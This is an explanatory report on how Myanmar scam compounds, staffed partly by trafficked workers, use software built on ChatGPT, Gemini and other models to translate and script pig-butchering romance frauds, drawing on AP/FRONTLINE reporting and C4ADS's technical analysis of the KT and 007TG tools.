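# How trafficked workers in Myanmar scam compounds use ChatGPT, Gemini and Starlink for pig-butchering fraud

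## Pig-butchering fraud and the scam compounds of Myanmar

On 30 June 2026, the Associated Press (AP) and the PBS investigative documentary programme FRONTLINE reported that criminal groups in Myanmar were defrauding people around the world with software built on American AI models, chiefly OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The main article, AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), tells the story of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a guarded site in Myanmar, where he had to pose online as a young woman named Ella. He worked on pig-butchering fraud, in which a stranger builds trust or romance online, then steers the person into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. *'Fake love' crypto scammers ensnare US victims* (Chopra and Goldhamer, 2024) explains that the name compares showing the target affection to fattening a hog before slaughter.

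ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, which are AI systems that produce and translate text. Other companies can use these models in their own products through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Most of the AI use that AP reported happened this way. The workers used third-party chat and translation programs, including KT and 007TG, which sent requests to the models.

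Three organisations helped AP with the technical work. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies global security, analysed the two programs. Its own report, C4ADS (2026), is dated 25 February and draws on the tools' source code and on interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking nonprofit, supplied satellite images and commercial advertising records that pair a device's location with the internet address it used. TRM Labs, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, traced the money. AP (2026) described the rest of the evidence in a separate methodology: tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos from scam centres, and interviews with 58 people who had lost money and with three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries. The 58 targets all lived in the United States, according to AP's September follow-up,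 *Scams in the US are at a record high*.

The evidence is extensive for this subject, but some parts are stronger than others. The advertising records cover 202,013 connections from four compounds, at intervals between February 2025 and January 2026, and include only devices that share their location. Some of the devices were running advertising fraud. AP removed the ones that a security company found, but warned that more might remain. All 58 people interviewed had lost money, between several thousand dollars and $4 million each, so their accounts describe successful frauds and can't show how often the fraud succeeds. AP found no evidence that the American companies had themselves broken the law.

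The June article is part of a series. FRONTLINE's *Inside the World of Scams* (2026) lists joint reporting from March 2025 onwards, and the documentary *Scammed* followed on 29 September 2026.

### How the fraud runs

Chris Colocousis, a divorced man in his sixties from Massachusetts, met "Eliza" when she contacted him on Facebook. She had a New York phone number and claimed to work in Atlanta for a prominent financial company, as he recounts in AP's *Two victims on opposite sides of the global scam industry* (2026). Other frauds of this kind open with a seemingly misdirected text about lunch plans or an appointment. The recipient replies that the sender has the wrong number, and the sender apologizes and uses the apology to start a conversation, according to AARP, the American association for older people.

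The scammer then begins the courtship, flattering the target at a pace AARP calls abnormally fast. Eliza suggested a video call, and the woman on the screen matched her Facebook photos, down to the little bags under her eyes. Colocousis took this as proof that she was real, but video is weaker proof than it used to be. Shreya Datta, a technology worker in Philadelphia who lost $450,000 to a supposed wine trader, had also seen her admirer on video, and Chopra and Goldhamer report that the fraudsters had digitally altered the footage. Nobody has established what happened on Colocousis's call.

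Scammers bring up money only after building a relationship with the target. An American financial professional who lost $1.2 million told the British broadcaster Channel 4 that investment came up only once the woman had earned his trust, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the interview in *Channel 4's Myanmar Scam Documentary Forces You to Feel Empathy*. The scammer then recommends a trading website or app, which may be a fake version of a legitimate investment platform. The compounds get such sites from specialist IT suppliers, according to Scherling (2025) in *How Technology and Regulatory Gaps Fuel Scam Compounds*. The target's deposit goes to the criminals, who can make the site display any balance they choose.

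That figure rises. Colocousis put in about $400,000 under Eliza's guidance (a later AP caption (2026) gives $405,000), and a screenshot of the app in AP's *Global Scams Technology Photo Essay* shows an account worth nearly $826,000. Fraudsters often let a target withdraw a little money because a successful withdrawal makes the fake platform look real. Texas Public Radio's *The growth of online scams and how to protect yourself* (2026) describes these small early withdrawals as a way to draw larger deposits, and the man who lost $1.2 million had made some.

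Targets then make larger deposits, which may exceed their own savings. Alice Lin, a widow in California, saw big gains on her statements. Her family recognised the fraud when her online friend "Justin" urged her to borrow from her daughter. Some payments are made in cash. Truță's *Crypto investment scam sends couriers to collect victims' cash, FBI warns* reports that the FBI has warned of couriers who collect it in person for fake crypto investments.

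The scam ends when the target tries to get the money back. The platform refuses, or the operators first ask for a further payment, which they also keep and may call a tax, a penalty or a withdrawal fee. FRONTLINE's *Most Scam Victims Get No Help and Some End Up Losing More* (2026) shows Simon, a widower in New York State who lost $800,000 to a woman called "Emily", beside a screenshot of his chat. One message reads "please release some of my own money. I need to eat." Another scammer later offered, for a fee, to connect him with the Secret Service to recover his losses. Of the 58 people AP interviewed, only Lin got any money back, through a settlement with her bank.

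Colocousis does not know where Eliza was, or whether he was talking to a person at all, so his case shows what the fraud looks like but is not evidence about Myanmar. Simon's case does provide such evidence, because AP and FRONTLINE used leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses to trace his money to a compound there. They also showed him Emily's fake profile and hundreds of pages of conversation that he had thought were encrypted.

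### What a compound is

A scam compound is a guarded site where many people carry out online fraud for a criminal group. Some are victims of trafficking and others are there by choice. The sites can be the size of a town. In April 2026 the Thai army took reporters around one it had seized just over the Cambodian border, and AP's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2026) reports 157 buildings on about 80 hectares. Scam companies filled 29 of them. The site also had dormitories, flats, villas and Chinese restaurants for several regional tastes. The army estimated that at least 10,000 people had lived there. In Myanmar, Shunda Park held about 3,000 workers before Karen National Union rebels took it.

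A large compound can divide the work of a scam in a way that a lone fraudster cannot. A desk in the Cambodian compound held a 24-page character sketch of "Mila", a rich gold-options trader with a husband who died of leukaemia, a daughter, school bullies and an uncle in South Africa. With a file like that, one worker can take over a conversation from another and stay in character. *FRONTLINE Kicks Off 45th Season with Exposé on Online Scams* (2026), a Random Length News review of the documentary, compares the arrangement to an assembly line, in which different people handle different parts of one false identity and dozens can step in for each other.

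Recruitment usually starts with a job advertisement. Scherling writes that Jalil Muyeke left Uganda for what he believed was a data entry job in Bangkok, but kidnappers met him in Thailand and took him across the border. His captors then made him pose as a woman and obtain two men's phone numbers a day. Abraham, an Ethiopian software graduate, thought he had a sales job in Bangkok. The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, told Scherling that the trafficking victims it had identified in this work were mostly men between 20 and 35, and that they came from more than 45 nationalities. Recruiters often look for people who speak several languages. Trafficking in which victims are forced to commit crimes is legally known as forced criminality.

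Violence and debt keep workers in the compounds. The United Nations has noted that compounds often release workers only when their families pay a ransom, and that people who try to escape risk torture or death. Koorimannil said he paid more than $5,000 to leave. Ransoms give the operators a second income from the same workers, including those who bring in little money from targets.

### Why the Thai border, and who guards it

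A recruit can fly to Bangkok for what looks like an ordinary job, and the rest of the journey is short. AP reported that a car took Koorimannil from the airport to the border, and the next morning armed men took him across the Moei River to a compound called Tai Chang. Thai police have no authority there, and Myanmar's police have had little since the military coup of 2021, which left what the *Random Length News* reviewer calls a law-enforcement vacuum. According to Scherling, the coronavirus pandemic had already emptied casinos and other buildings and left many people ready to travel for work.

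Experts told the French news agency AFP (2025) that most of the centres around Myawaddy, the town on the Myanmar side of the border, belong to Chinese-led crime syndicates that work with local militias. The militias provide the land and guns for the syndicates' fraud operations. The two most important militias are made up of ethnic Karen, a people of eastern Myanmar.

The Karen National Army (KNA), also known as the Karen Border Guard Force, is affiliated with Myanmar's military. It protects most of the compounds along the Thai border, among them KK Park, the best known. When the US Treasury designated the KNA a transnational criminal organisation in May 2025, it said that the militia had provided security for KK Park and had profited by leasing land to criminal syndicates. The Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA) controls the territory of Tai Chang and of Deko Park. Treasury sanctioned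 it in November 2025 for supporting scam centres, and freed workers from Tai Chang have reported torture and beatings by DKBA soldiers. (The Karen National Union, which seized Shunda Park, is a separate organisation and fights on the pro-democracy side.)

KK Park lasted largely because its guards, the KNA, were allied with the state that would have had to close it. Under foreign pressure, the militias promised in February 2025 to eradicate the compounds, yet by October AFP had satellite and drone images of rapid new construction around Myawaddy. The army raided KK Park that month and later bombed it, but *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reports that the trade survived. AP has since verified images of 25 compounds that appeared or grew after the raids, and some of them get online through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company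 SpaceX.

### How much money, and how many people

No official figure measures how much the Myanmar compounds steal. The published figures cover other, mostly broader categories. The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, each add up the complaints they receive. Of the figures below, only the Treasury's is specific to the region.

| Amount | Year | What it covers | Reported by |
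|---|---|---|---|
| $15.9 billion | 2025 | Scam losses that Americans reported to the FTC | AP |
| Nearly $200 billion | 2024 | The FTC's estimate of real losses, including unreported ones | AP |
| $20.9 billion | 2025 | Losses from all internet-enabled crime reported to the FBI | Texas Public Radio |
| About $11.4 billion | 2025 | The part of the FBI total that involved cryptocurrency | Texas Public Radio |
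| About $10 billion | 2024 | The Treasury's figure for American losses to scams from Southeast Asia | IBTimes UK |

Losses reported to the FTC in 2025 were 25% higher than the year before, which puts the 2024 total between $12 billion and $13 billion. The agency's estimate of real losses in 2024 is therefore about fifteen times what people reported. Almost all of that estimate is an adjustment for unreported losses, and its size depends on how many victims the agency assumes never report. Adjusting upward is reasonable, since shame keeps many people quiet (Simon has not told most of his family), but the right amount is uncertain. The Consumer Federation of America made a similar adjustment to the FBI's 2024 figures and arrived at $119 billion.

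Neither total measures pig-butchering alone. Romance scams accounted for about $1.47 billion of the losses reported to the FTC in 2025, less than a tenth of the total, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026). That figure is probably too low for pig-butchering, because a person who lost savings on a fake trading platform may well report an investment fraud and not mention the romance. The FBI's cryptocurrency figure is too high, because it includes crimes that involved no courtship.

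The Treasury's $10 billion figure is the most relevant to the compounds. It was 66% higher than the year before, but it covers Cambodia, Laos and the rest of the region as well as Myanmar. It also equals roughly four-fifths of all the losses Americans reported to the FTC for 2024, so it probably includes some that were never reported there. A 2024 University of Texas study, cited by the Pulitzer Center, estimated that the syndicates had stolen at least $75 billion worldwide since 2020, as they turned increasingly from Chinese targets to Western ones. The business can be concentrated in large networks. TRM Labs calculated that the one behind Alice Lin's "Justin" ran dozens of different scams and took in at least $800 million between January 2022 and September 2024.

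Estimates of the workforce are even rougher. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates, repeated by Texas Public Radio, that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar might be held captive and forced to run online scams. The office's latest regional figure, about 300,000, covers workers caught up in the industry, who may not all be captives. Both figures predate or overlap a period of raids and releases. PBS's *They Were Forced To Scam Others Worldwide* reported that when militias emptied some compounds in early 2025, thousands of people came out and waited on the border for a way home. If the 2023 estimate was even roughly right, most of the workers were still inside the compounds.

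## What the trafficked workers described

### Koorimannil's month at Tai Chang

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil and his best friend answered an online job advertisement. They expected to promote tourism in Thailand, according to Dagens PS's *Han lurades in i bluffabriken*, a Swedish retelling of the AP story. Instead, traffickers took them from Bangkok across the border to Tai Chang.

There he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and was told to make each target fall in love within four days. He told AP that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, across dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks. They beat him when he did badly, and he said his hands would shake and sweat when they came near his computer.

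He got out after he and his friend found a middleman who arranged ransoms, and each paid 500,000 rupees (about $5,300). By then he had worked with KT for about a month, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. *Incident 1588* notes that the dates of his captivity are undisclosed, so it is impossible to say which versions of ChatGPT or Gemini the software was using. He was back in Kerala, in southern India, by 12 March 2026, when an AP photographer took his picture there.

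Koorimannil, who spoke to AP in his native Malayalam, had targets including a pastry chef in Turkey, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a port officer in Argentina and a security guard in Poland. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* explains that the two software suites used in the compounds translate between dozens of languages, generate automatic replies, help to build believable characters and track each worker's performance. Koorimannil is very unlikely to have known all his targets' languages, and with this software he did not need to. Workers kept the conversations going under false names and were punished when those conversations produced too little.

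"Everyone is a robot there," Koorimannil said of the compound. He was probably talking about the people rather than the software. He had to play an assigned character on dozens of profiles, to a deadline, with a supervisor behind him who might hit him. AP put the remark right after a sentence about the software, and some later articles took it as a comment on automation. It is not evidence that bots had replaced the workers, since he was himself a worker at a keyboard.

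### What 50,000 targets in a month implies

Koorimannil smuggled records out of Tai Chang. Based on those records, AP reported that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, or roughly 1,700 a day. Other trafficked workers have described 16-hour days. If he worked the same hours, he or his software contacted someone new about every 35 seconds.

This is hard to reconcile with a four-day courtship unless nearly all the contacts ended early. If he always had exactly 100 chats open, each lasted the full four days, a new one replaced it at once and he had no days off, he could complete 100 courtships every four days. That makes about 750 in a 30-day month, or 1.5% of 50,000. The other 49,000 or so people can have received little more than an opening message and perhaps a short exchange.

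The estimate of 750 rests on crude assumptions. He said "more than 100" chats, and if the true number was 200, the estimate rises to 1,500 courtships, or 3% of the 50,000. Many targets must have stopped answering after a day or two, making room for others, so more than 750 people may have talked with Ella, but fewer than 750 for all four days. No plausible change to the assumptions brings the total near 50,000. For that many people to pass through 100 open chats in a month, the average chat could last only about an hour and a half, even with chats running day and night.

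He split sixteen hours a day among 100 chats, so even the people who stayed got just under ten minutes each per day, or less than 40 minutes over the four days. He can't have written many long, thoughtful messages at that rate, especially in languages he didn't know.

A larger doubt is whether all 50,000 targets were Koorimannil's, as AP reports. If the records covered a list that several workers shared, his own total would be lower and the share of real conversations higher. If ten workers split the list equally, for instance, each would have had 5,000 targets, and 750 courtships would be 15% of them. The records do seem to hold more than telephone numbers, because AP could pick out a widowed tailor in Kurdistan and a building painter in Germany. Somebody had learned those details in conversation or from the targets' public profiles.

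None of this shows how many people lost money. According to the Dagens PS headline, Koorimannil was forced to con 50,000 victims, but that figure counts the people the fraud targeted, and the number who paid could be a tiny fraction of it.

### Workers who used chatbots directly

Okindo, a former worker at another Asian compound, used ChatGPT directly, whereas Koorimannil's software called the AI models in the background. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes how Okindo posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer who had made a lot of money in cryptocurrency. His targets were American estate agents, who asked him about crypto and about house prices in particular towns. He believed that one wrong detail would give him away, so he copied their questions into ChatGPT to get credible answers.

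Okindo's bosses had written the rest of the story in scripts that laid out the fraud day by day over a week, including when to talk about property and when to mention crypto. Koorimannil's bosses set a four-day timetable. Okindo needed AI to supply local knowledge on demand, because he was dealing with professionals who could test him on their own subject. Koorimannil needed it to write to people in at least 17 countries at once.

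Former workers' accounts depend on memory, but OpenAI has published evidence drawn from what users typed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a network of accounts that probably operated from Preah Sihanouk province in Cambodia. The users ran investment, romance and gambling frauds and also impersonated law enforcement. They had ChatGPT translate and write messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and researched dating profiles to make their false identities more convincing. They divided the work into the "ping" (the first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (getting the money).

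The same network used ChatGPT to manage its workers. Users drafted internal announcements, translated messages between staff, and kept notes on debts, fines, salary deductions and visa overstays. They also made social media advertisements that offered new recruits flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. An advertisement drew Koorimannil to Bangkok, although nothing connects this network to his.

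Some of the conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, and some users worried about being held legally responsible for crimes. Help Net Security cautions that these exchanges do not establish what happened to any individual. It is also hard to tell who was typing, because one network's logs may include both a manager recording a worker's fines and a captive asking about prison. The logs are good evidence that a Cambodian operation used ChatGPT on both its targets and its staff. They make the accounts from Myanmar more believable but do not confirm any detail of life at Tai Chang.

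Scam scripts do not depend on AI. Workers at a complex that the Philippine authorities raided in March 2024 had been following a script in which they posed as a senior employee of China's state oil company and sold crude oil futures to Chinese targets, according to Fortune (2025). Mohammad Shafiqul Islam, a Bangladeshi who says a Cambodian compound held him for 17 days, told the Dhaka newspaper Prothom Alo (*Cambodia scam centre*) that he was given one script in Hindi and one in English to memorise, and started in the "calling room" the next day. A caller like him could use only the languages he spoke, a limit that did not apply to Koorimannil, who worked by text.

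### Quotas and punishment

Koorimannil's supervisors beat him for poor results. Fortune reports the same practice in compounds across the region, where bosses often confiscate passports and only senior managers and trusted lieutenants can move freely.

The first account concerns two men from the Indian state of Karnataka who answered a Facebook advertisement and flew to Bangkok in July. The Indian Express' *From Facebook ad to Myanmar cyber scam camp* describes the statement one of them, a 32-year-old who had worked in outsourcing, gave police. A company in Myanmar's Kayin State, which borders Thailand, took their passports and gave them an agreement to sign. On their floor, 70 to 80 Indians worked under Chinese control, and the two men's job was to defraud Indians living in the United States.

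The men worked 16 hours a day and could use a mobile phone for one hour. The company expected them to sleep for six hours, and guards checked the rooms and punished anyone awake. Punishments escalated from a warning for a first violation to 50 to 100 sit-ups for a second, then ten rounds of running, then electric shocks. Repeat offenders went to a dark room and got one meal a day. The men said the company also punished mistakes.

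The worker in the other case, Swapnil Salunkhe, had not come home. A graphic designer from Maharashtra, he left for Bangkok on 4 June for a job that promised 70,000 rupees a month. Three days later he told his wife that agents had taken his passport. According to Hindustan Times' *Beed graphic designer trafficked to Myanmar after falling for fake job ad*, she alleges in her police complaint that his captors make him work 16 to 18 hours a day and give him electric shocks if he misses his targets. He also told her that he had seen the operators kill two or three captives to frighten the rest. This is the gravest allegation in these accounts and among the least certain, because the police heard it second-hand and had only begun to investigate.

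The compounds also punish workers financially. In the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned, managers kept notes on fines, loans and salary deductions. A worker fined for poor results falls further into debt, which then becomes a reason to keep him.

Release can depend on money or a lucky connection. Shafiqul says he paid $3,200, less than Koorimannil did. A relative of the Karnataka men was a driver for an official in India's central government, who raised the alarm. The Indian Express credits their rescue to the official's alert and to the police unit that then contacted Indian diplomats in Myanmar.

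### Records, photographs and memory

The evidence behind Koorimannil's story varies in strength from one part to the next.

| Part of the account | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries | Records he smuggled out |
| KT as the software in use | A Tai Chang worker's screenshot, later matched to the product |
| Beatings for poor results | His word, a photograph of injuries, and similar reports from others at Tai Chang |
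| More than 100 chats at once | His word |
| The four-day instruction | His word |

Koorimannil has a photograph on his phone of injuries that he said his employers inflicted for underperformance, according to a caption in Associated Press' *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026). The photograph can show that he was hurt, but not who did it or why. Other freed workers who reported torture at Tai Chang blamed soldiers of the DKBA militia, according to AP. Both accounts could be true, but violence by soldiers does not directly corroborate his account of violence by his employers.

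Former workers took part in defrauding people and some fear prosecution, so they have a reason to stress coercion, and their accounts deserve some caution. But Koorimannil handed over records that make him look worse, since they show how many people he was used against. Shafiqul, Salunkhe's wife and the Karnataka men all describe electric shocks, and they were talking about different sites to different police forces and reporters. It seems much more likely that shocks are common in these places than that all of them invented the same detail. Individual stories are harder to check. Prothom Alo confirmed some of Shafiqul's travel documents and payments but could not verify that anyone had held or tortured him.

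The accounts of AI use are also limited because a worker may know what a tool does for him but not which company's model produced a translation. Okindo could name ChatGPT because he opened it himself. Koorimannil's link to ChatGPT and Gemini comes from the technical analysis of KT, and his own testimony is useful mainly for how the work felt and how fast he had to do it.

Some retellings overstate AP's account of Koorimannil. IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There'* says he escaped from the compound, but he bought his release. It also describes workers routinely relying on ChatGPT and Gemini to write their messages, which suggests they typed into the chatbots. In AP's account, he used software built on the models. The AI Incident Database also blurs this distinction by listing OpenAI and Google, alongside the makers of the scam platform, as alleged developers of the system the compound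 used, although the two companies made the underlying models and other firms built the product.

The most important change IBTimes UK made was to the deadline. Koorimannil said he had four days to make someone fall in love. IBTimes UK first reports a four-day limit for "romantic or financial" commitment, then writes that workers typically pushed targets to transfer money within four days of first contact. A target who is in love by the fourth day may not pay until weeks later, so his testimony shows how long the courtship was meant to last, but not how long the whole fraud took.

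## How the software uses ChatGPT, Gemini and other models

Koorimannil's screenshot showed investigators that the program on his computer at Tai Chang was called KT. C4ADS had to take the software apart to find out which AI models it used. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) reported the results in February, four months before AP published its story.

He examined three programs. KT Smart Translation, the product on Koorimannil's screen, combines chat with translation. SCRM Champion and CloudSeven belong to the 007TG suite. Workers use SCRM Champion to manage conversations with targets, and bosses use CloudSeven to watch the workers' screens. All three are intermediary software, which connects the user to the AI models. KT matters most for Myanmar because Di Girolamo ties 007TG to scammers in the Philippines. SCRM Champion and CloudSeven are good evidence of what this kind of software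 can do, but Koorimannil's evidence concerns only KT.

### How C4ADS identified the models

Installing software that criminals use is risky, and *Before the First Click* (Kolobrodova, 2026) describes how C4ADS assessed the likely dangers to its researchers before it began. The analysts then downloaded and unpacked KT and CloudSeven. The developers built both with Electron, a free framework for turning web code into a desktop application. Electron applications keep their code in a single archive file, which anyone with the application can open.

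That archive normally holds the whole front end, the part of a program that runs on the user's own computer. The rest usually runs on the vendor's servers, which the analysts had no access to. They could therefore see which AI services a program was able to call, but not what requests workers sent or how many.

This approach failed on SCRM Champion because its developers had encrypted the code. But they had also published help pages listing the two APIs it uses, one from OpenAI and one from Dify, a platform for building applications on top of language models. The analysts could not tell which OpenAI models SCRM Champion called, or whether it also called other companies' models. They learned more from a 2024 advertisement on a freelancing site. An anonymous client, apparently connected to 007TG, was looking for an engineer to build SCRM Champion and listed what it should do. The advertisement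 is good evidence of what the client wanted, but the engineer may not have delivered all of it.

The analysts tried to identify the model behind two of KT's chatbots by opening a trial version and asking the bots which model they ran on. Both answered GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This is weak evidence, because a language model can't reliably inspect itself and its answer may come from its training text or from instructions the operator wrote. The bots could have been running a different OpenAI model or another company's.

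Kolobrodova writes that the investigation later led OpenAI to cut off one scam tool's access to its models. So it is fairly certain that at least one of these products ran on OpenAI's models, though the model may not have been GPT-4.

| Feature | AI model or service | How C4ADS knows |
|---|---|---|
| KT translation | Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT, Papago | KT's website; the analysts also unpacked its front-end code |
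| KT roleplay bot and web search bot | GPT-4 | The bots' own answers |
| KT Gemini bot | Gemini | The bot carries the model's name |
| KT bug-reporting bot | Unknown | It takes only bug reports |
| SCRM Champion assistant | OpenAI models, Dify | Published help pages |
| CloudSeven | More than 20 models and providers | Front-end code |
| CloudSeven screen monitoring | Unknown, possibly none | A separate file the analysts could not resolve |

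The Associated Press reported that ChatGPT played the most prominent role in the two suites, along with Gemini. The technical evidence supports this only in terms of how many features use each company's models. OpenAI's models are behind one of KT's translation options, SCRM Champion's assistant, and probably two of KT's chatbots. Gemini is behind one KT chatbot, and both companies' models appear in CloudSeven's code. Only the vendors and the AI companies could say how much text each model processed for scammers.

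### One message through KT

Nobody has published a record of a real message passing through KT, but Di Girolamo describes its features in enough detail to reconstruct the route a message would take, for example between Koorimannil and one target, a pastry chef in Turkey.

The worker first logs in to his fake profiles inside KT, which supports 14 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and the Vietnamese messaging app Zalo. The chef writes to Ella in Turkish from his ordinary app. His message appears in the worker's KT window, alongside the worker's other open conversations.

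KT then passes the Turkish text to Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT or South Korea's Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. Di Girolamo describes all four as powered by large language models, but only ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot. The others are dedicated translation services, and Google Translate is a separate product from Gemini. If a worker's copy of KT used DeepL, none of the translation would go through OpenAI. Much of what Koorimannil sent may therefore never have passed through ChatGPT, even though his software offered it.

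The worker then has to reply. At Tai Chang, according to AP, Koorimannil's job was to cut and paste replies from scripts his bosses had generated. But scripts can't cover every question. If the chef asked Ella which bakeries she liked in Singapore, a worker could ask one of KT's chatbots without leaving the conversation, then adapt the answer.

KT translates the reply into Turkish, the chef's language, and sends it from Ella's account. The phrasing may be odd, but that need not make him suspicious, since Ella is supposed to be a foreigner.

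KT also keeps a log of the chat, which an overseer can have translated into Chinese at any time. The target, the worker and the overseer may therefore each use a different language. Without these translations, a Chinese-run compound with workers from dozens of countries would have great trouble supervising them, because few managers could read what their staff were writing.

The log also makes it harder for a captive to resist. If a worker warned the chef in Turkish or asked him for help, his supervisor could read the message in Chinese. At 1,700 new targets a day for one worker, supervisors could have read only a small sample of the chats, but the worker could not know which ones.

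KT's menus also suggest who uses the software. The program runs in more than a dozen languages, including Burmese, Filipino, Nepali, Sinhala, Arabic, Amharic and Oromo (both spoken in Ethiopia), and Mizo, from the part of north-east India that borders Myanmar. The targets never see these menus, so the choice of languages reflects the expected workforce, and KT's website presents it as support for employees from many countries. The list fits what is known about where the compounds find their workers. It doesn't prove that KT is aimed at criminals, because Chinese companies also employ people legally in Ethiopia and Nepal, but Mizo has fewer than about a million speakers and seems an odd choice for a general business product.

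Di Girolamo argues that such translation lets scam operators recruit workers regardless of the languages they speak. KT at least makes this possible, since using it takes little more than reading one of the menu languages and pasting text into a box.

### KT's four chatbots

KT's chatbots appear beside the chat with a target, and a worker can switch between them mid-conversation. The most elaborate, the roleplay bot, stores facts the user enters about a profession or industry, then suggests replies that someone in that field might give. A worker posing as a gold trader could enter a few pages about the gold market and ask how a trader would answer a target's question about last week's fall in prices.

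Language models do not normally retain anything between API requests, so developers store the user's notes and send them to the model again with each question. KT's developers probably did the same. The stored notes serve the same purpose as the 24-page character sketch of "Mila" that the Thai army found in a Cambodian compound, but someone can take over the role without first reading them through.

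Okindo, the worker who posed as a Texas rancher, got similar help by pasting estate agents' questions into ChatGPT. He also used it to improvise new approaches, and Insurance Journal reports his claim that some of them got more money out of people scammers had already defrauded. With the roleplay bot, a worker doesn't have to switch windows or explain the character again each time. It is hard to say how much better its answers are than the ones Okindo got, since both probably came from OpenAI's models.

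KT's second bot searches the web, so workers can look up facts without leaving the program. Its output, like the roleplay bot's, described the underlying model as GPT-4. The third is an ordinary Gemini chatbot, which can answer the same sort of technical question. The last bot only takes and tracks bug reports, a routine feature in commercial software.

All four seem to reply in Chinese by default, even when the user asks in another language, and the roleplay bot's built-in instructions are also in Chinese. Di Girolamo concludes from this that Chinese speakers probably built KT and expected most of its users to speak Chinese. But KT also has menus in Amharic and Mizo, possibly because different people used different parts of the program. Workers from Ethiopia or India may have used the chat window and the translation, while Chinese-speaking bosses used the bots to work out characters and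 scripts. This is a guess, though it would fit AP's description of Koorimannil pasting in replies from his bosses' scripts. Workers could also use the bots themselves by asking for English or running the answers through KT's own translation.

In the summary on its website, C4ADS (2026) writes that chatbots like the roleplay bot "likely" help scammers deceive targets and "may" let people with little education play technical roles. Its analysts tried a trial version of the bot, and it worked. Establishing whether workers in Myanmar relied on it, or ignored it and pasted from the script, would require testimony or chat logs.

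### SCRM Champion's replies and records

SCRM probably stands for "social customer relationship management". Ordinary companies use customer relationship software to record who their customers are, who last spoke to each one and how close each is to buying. SCRM Champion does this for conversations on social media. It puts 15 platforms, most of them social media, on one screen, so the user can move between accounts and conversations without opening each app. The platforms include WhatsApp, Telegram, LINE, Facebook Messenger and Instagram.

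In January 2025 the vendor announced an AI assistant for the program. Di Girolamo reports that it creates automatic replies and suggests follow-up messages. A worker still decides whether to send a suggested message, while an automatic reply can go out when the worker is busy with someone else. Automatic replies would suit the first few exchanges with a new target, which vary little and mostly go no further. They would be riskier later, when a target asks a personal question and a strange answer could end the fraud. Nobody has published data on how much scammers let the assistant run unattended.

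Automatic replies may not explain how Koorimannil reached 50,000 targets in a month. He used KT, and Di Girolamo does not mention automatic replies when describing its features. AP writes that the tools Koorimannil used needed "scant human intervention", but it also describes him cutting and pasting, which means a person still handled each message.

SCRM Champion's assistant can send requests directly to OpenAI's API or through Dify, which gives the developer more control. The developer can use Dify to chain several model calls into one automatic process. For example, the first call could summarize the conversation, the second draft a reply, and the third translate it into the target's language. The developer can also switch models without rewriting the program and filter data before it reaches an AI company. Legitimate businesses use Dify in all these ways.

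The 2024 advertisement for an engineer describes translation in more detail than the help pages do. The client wanted the program to translate written and spoken messages automatically and to extract text from images with one click, using services such as ChatGPT, Google, DeepL, Microsoft and China's iFlytek and Youdao. Translating speech would let the program's users handle targets who preferred voice notes as easily as those who typed.

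The client also asked for reverse translation, which probably means translating a message back into the original language as a check. If a worker writes "I miss you" and the Turkish version comes back as "I have lost you", he can spot the error before the target does, even if he knows no Turkish. The client also wanted users to be able to send a text to "customer service" for a person to check the translation, though the advertisement does not specify who that person would be. These requests suggest that, in 2024 at least, the client did not entirely trust machine translation with messages that had to sound right.

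The client also wanted a system for managing "leads", the sales term for possible customers. It would track new conversations and friend requests across all the platforms and flag cases where the target made contact first. These targets have already shown some interest, so a scammer would want to find them quickly.

Users could also check whether anyone else in their network had already talked to a target. Without this check, two workers might approach the same man as different women with the same photographs or backstory. The program was meant to let users share and export leads, and the vendor advertised automatic transfers and follow-ups. One worker could start a conversation and another could use the record to take it over, while the target still believed he was talking to one woman.

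This transfer process doesn't require AI, although Di Girolamo thinks, based on the vendor's advertising, that AI appears to run it too. Checking whether a colleague has already written to someone is an ordinary database search, and companies were passing customers from one salesperson to another long before language models existed. The records may well be as useful to a large fraud as the AI replies are, because they let dozens of workers cooperate on thousands of targets without interfering with each other's work.

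Much of the rest of the 007TG suite also needed no language model. Its website recommended 13 products, some from affiliated companies. Like SCRM Champion, two of the others offered AI translation and automatic replies, one for WhatsApp and one for Telegram. Most of the remaining products were for finding people to contact, messaging them in bulk, and running many accounts despite the platforms' efforts to ban them. The WhatsApp product could transfer data from a banned account, so scammers might lose a profile but keep everything they knew about the target.

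### Monitoring the workers

007TG marketed CloudSeven as a monitoring system for company offices. It lets an employer watch employees' desktops remotely, takes screenshots at random moments and records working hours. It also produces reports on employees' behaviour, which the vendor says AI generates partly from the screenshots. Another feature records commuting time. This is useless in a compound where workers sleep on site under guard, which suggests that the developers also had ordinary offices in mind, or at least wanted to appear to.

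In the front-end code, the analysts found connections to more than 20 AI models and providers. American ones include OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Grok and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek, Qwen and several others are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Some, such as Microsoft's Azure, are cloud services where customers can use other companies' models.

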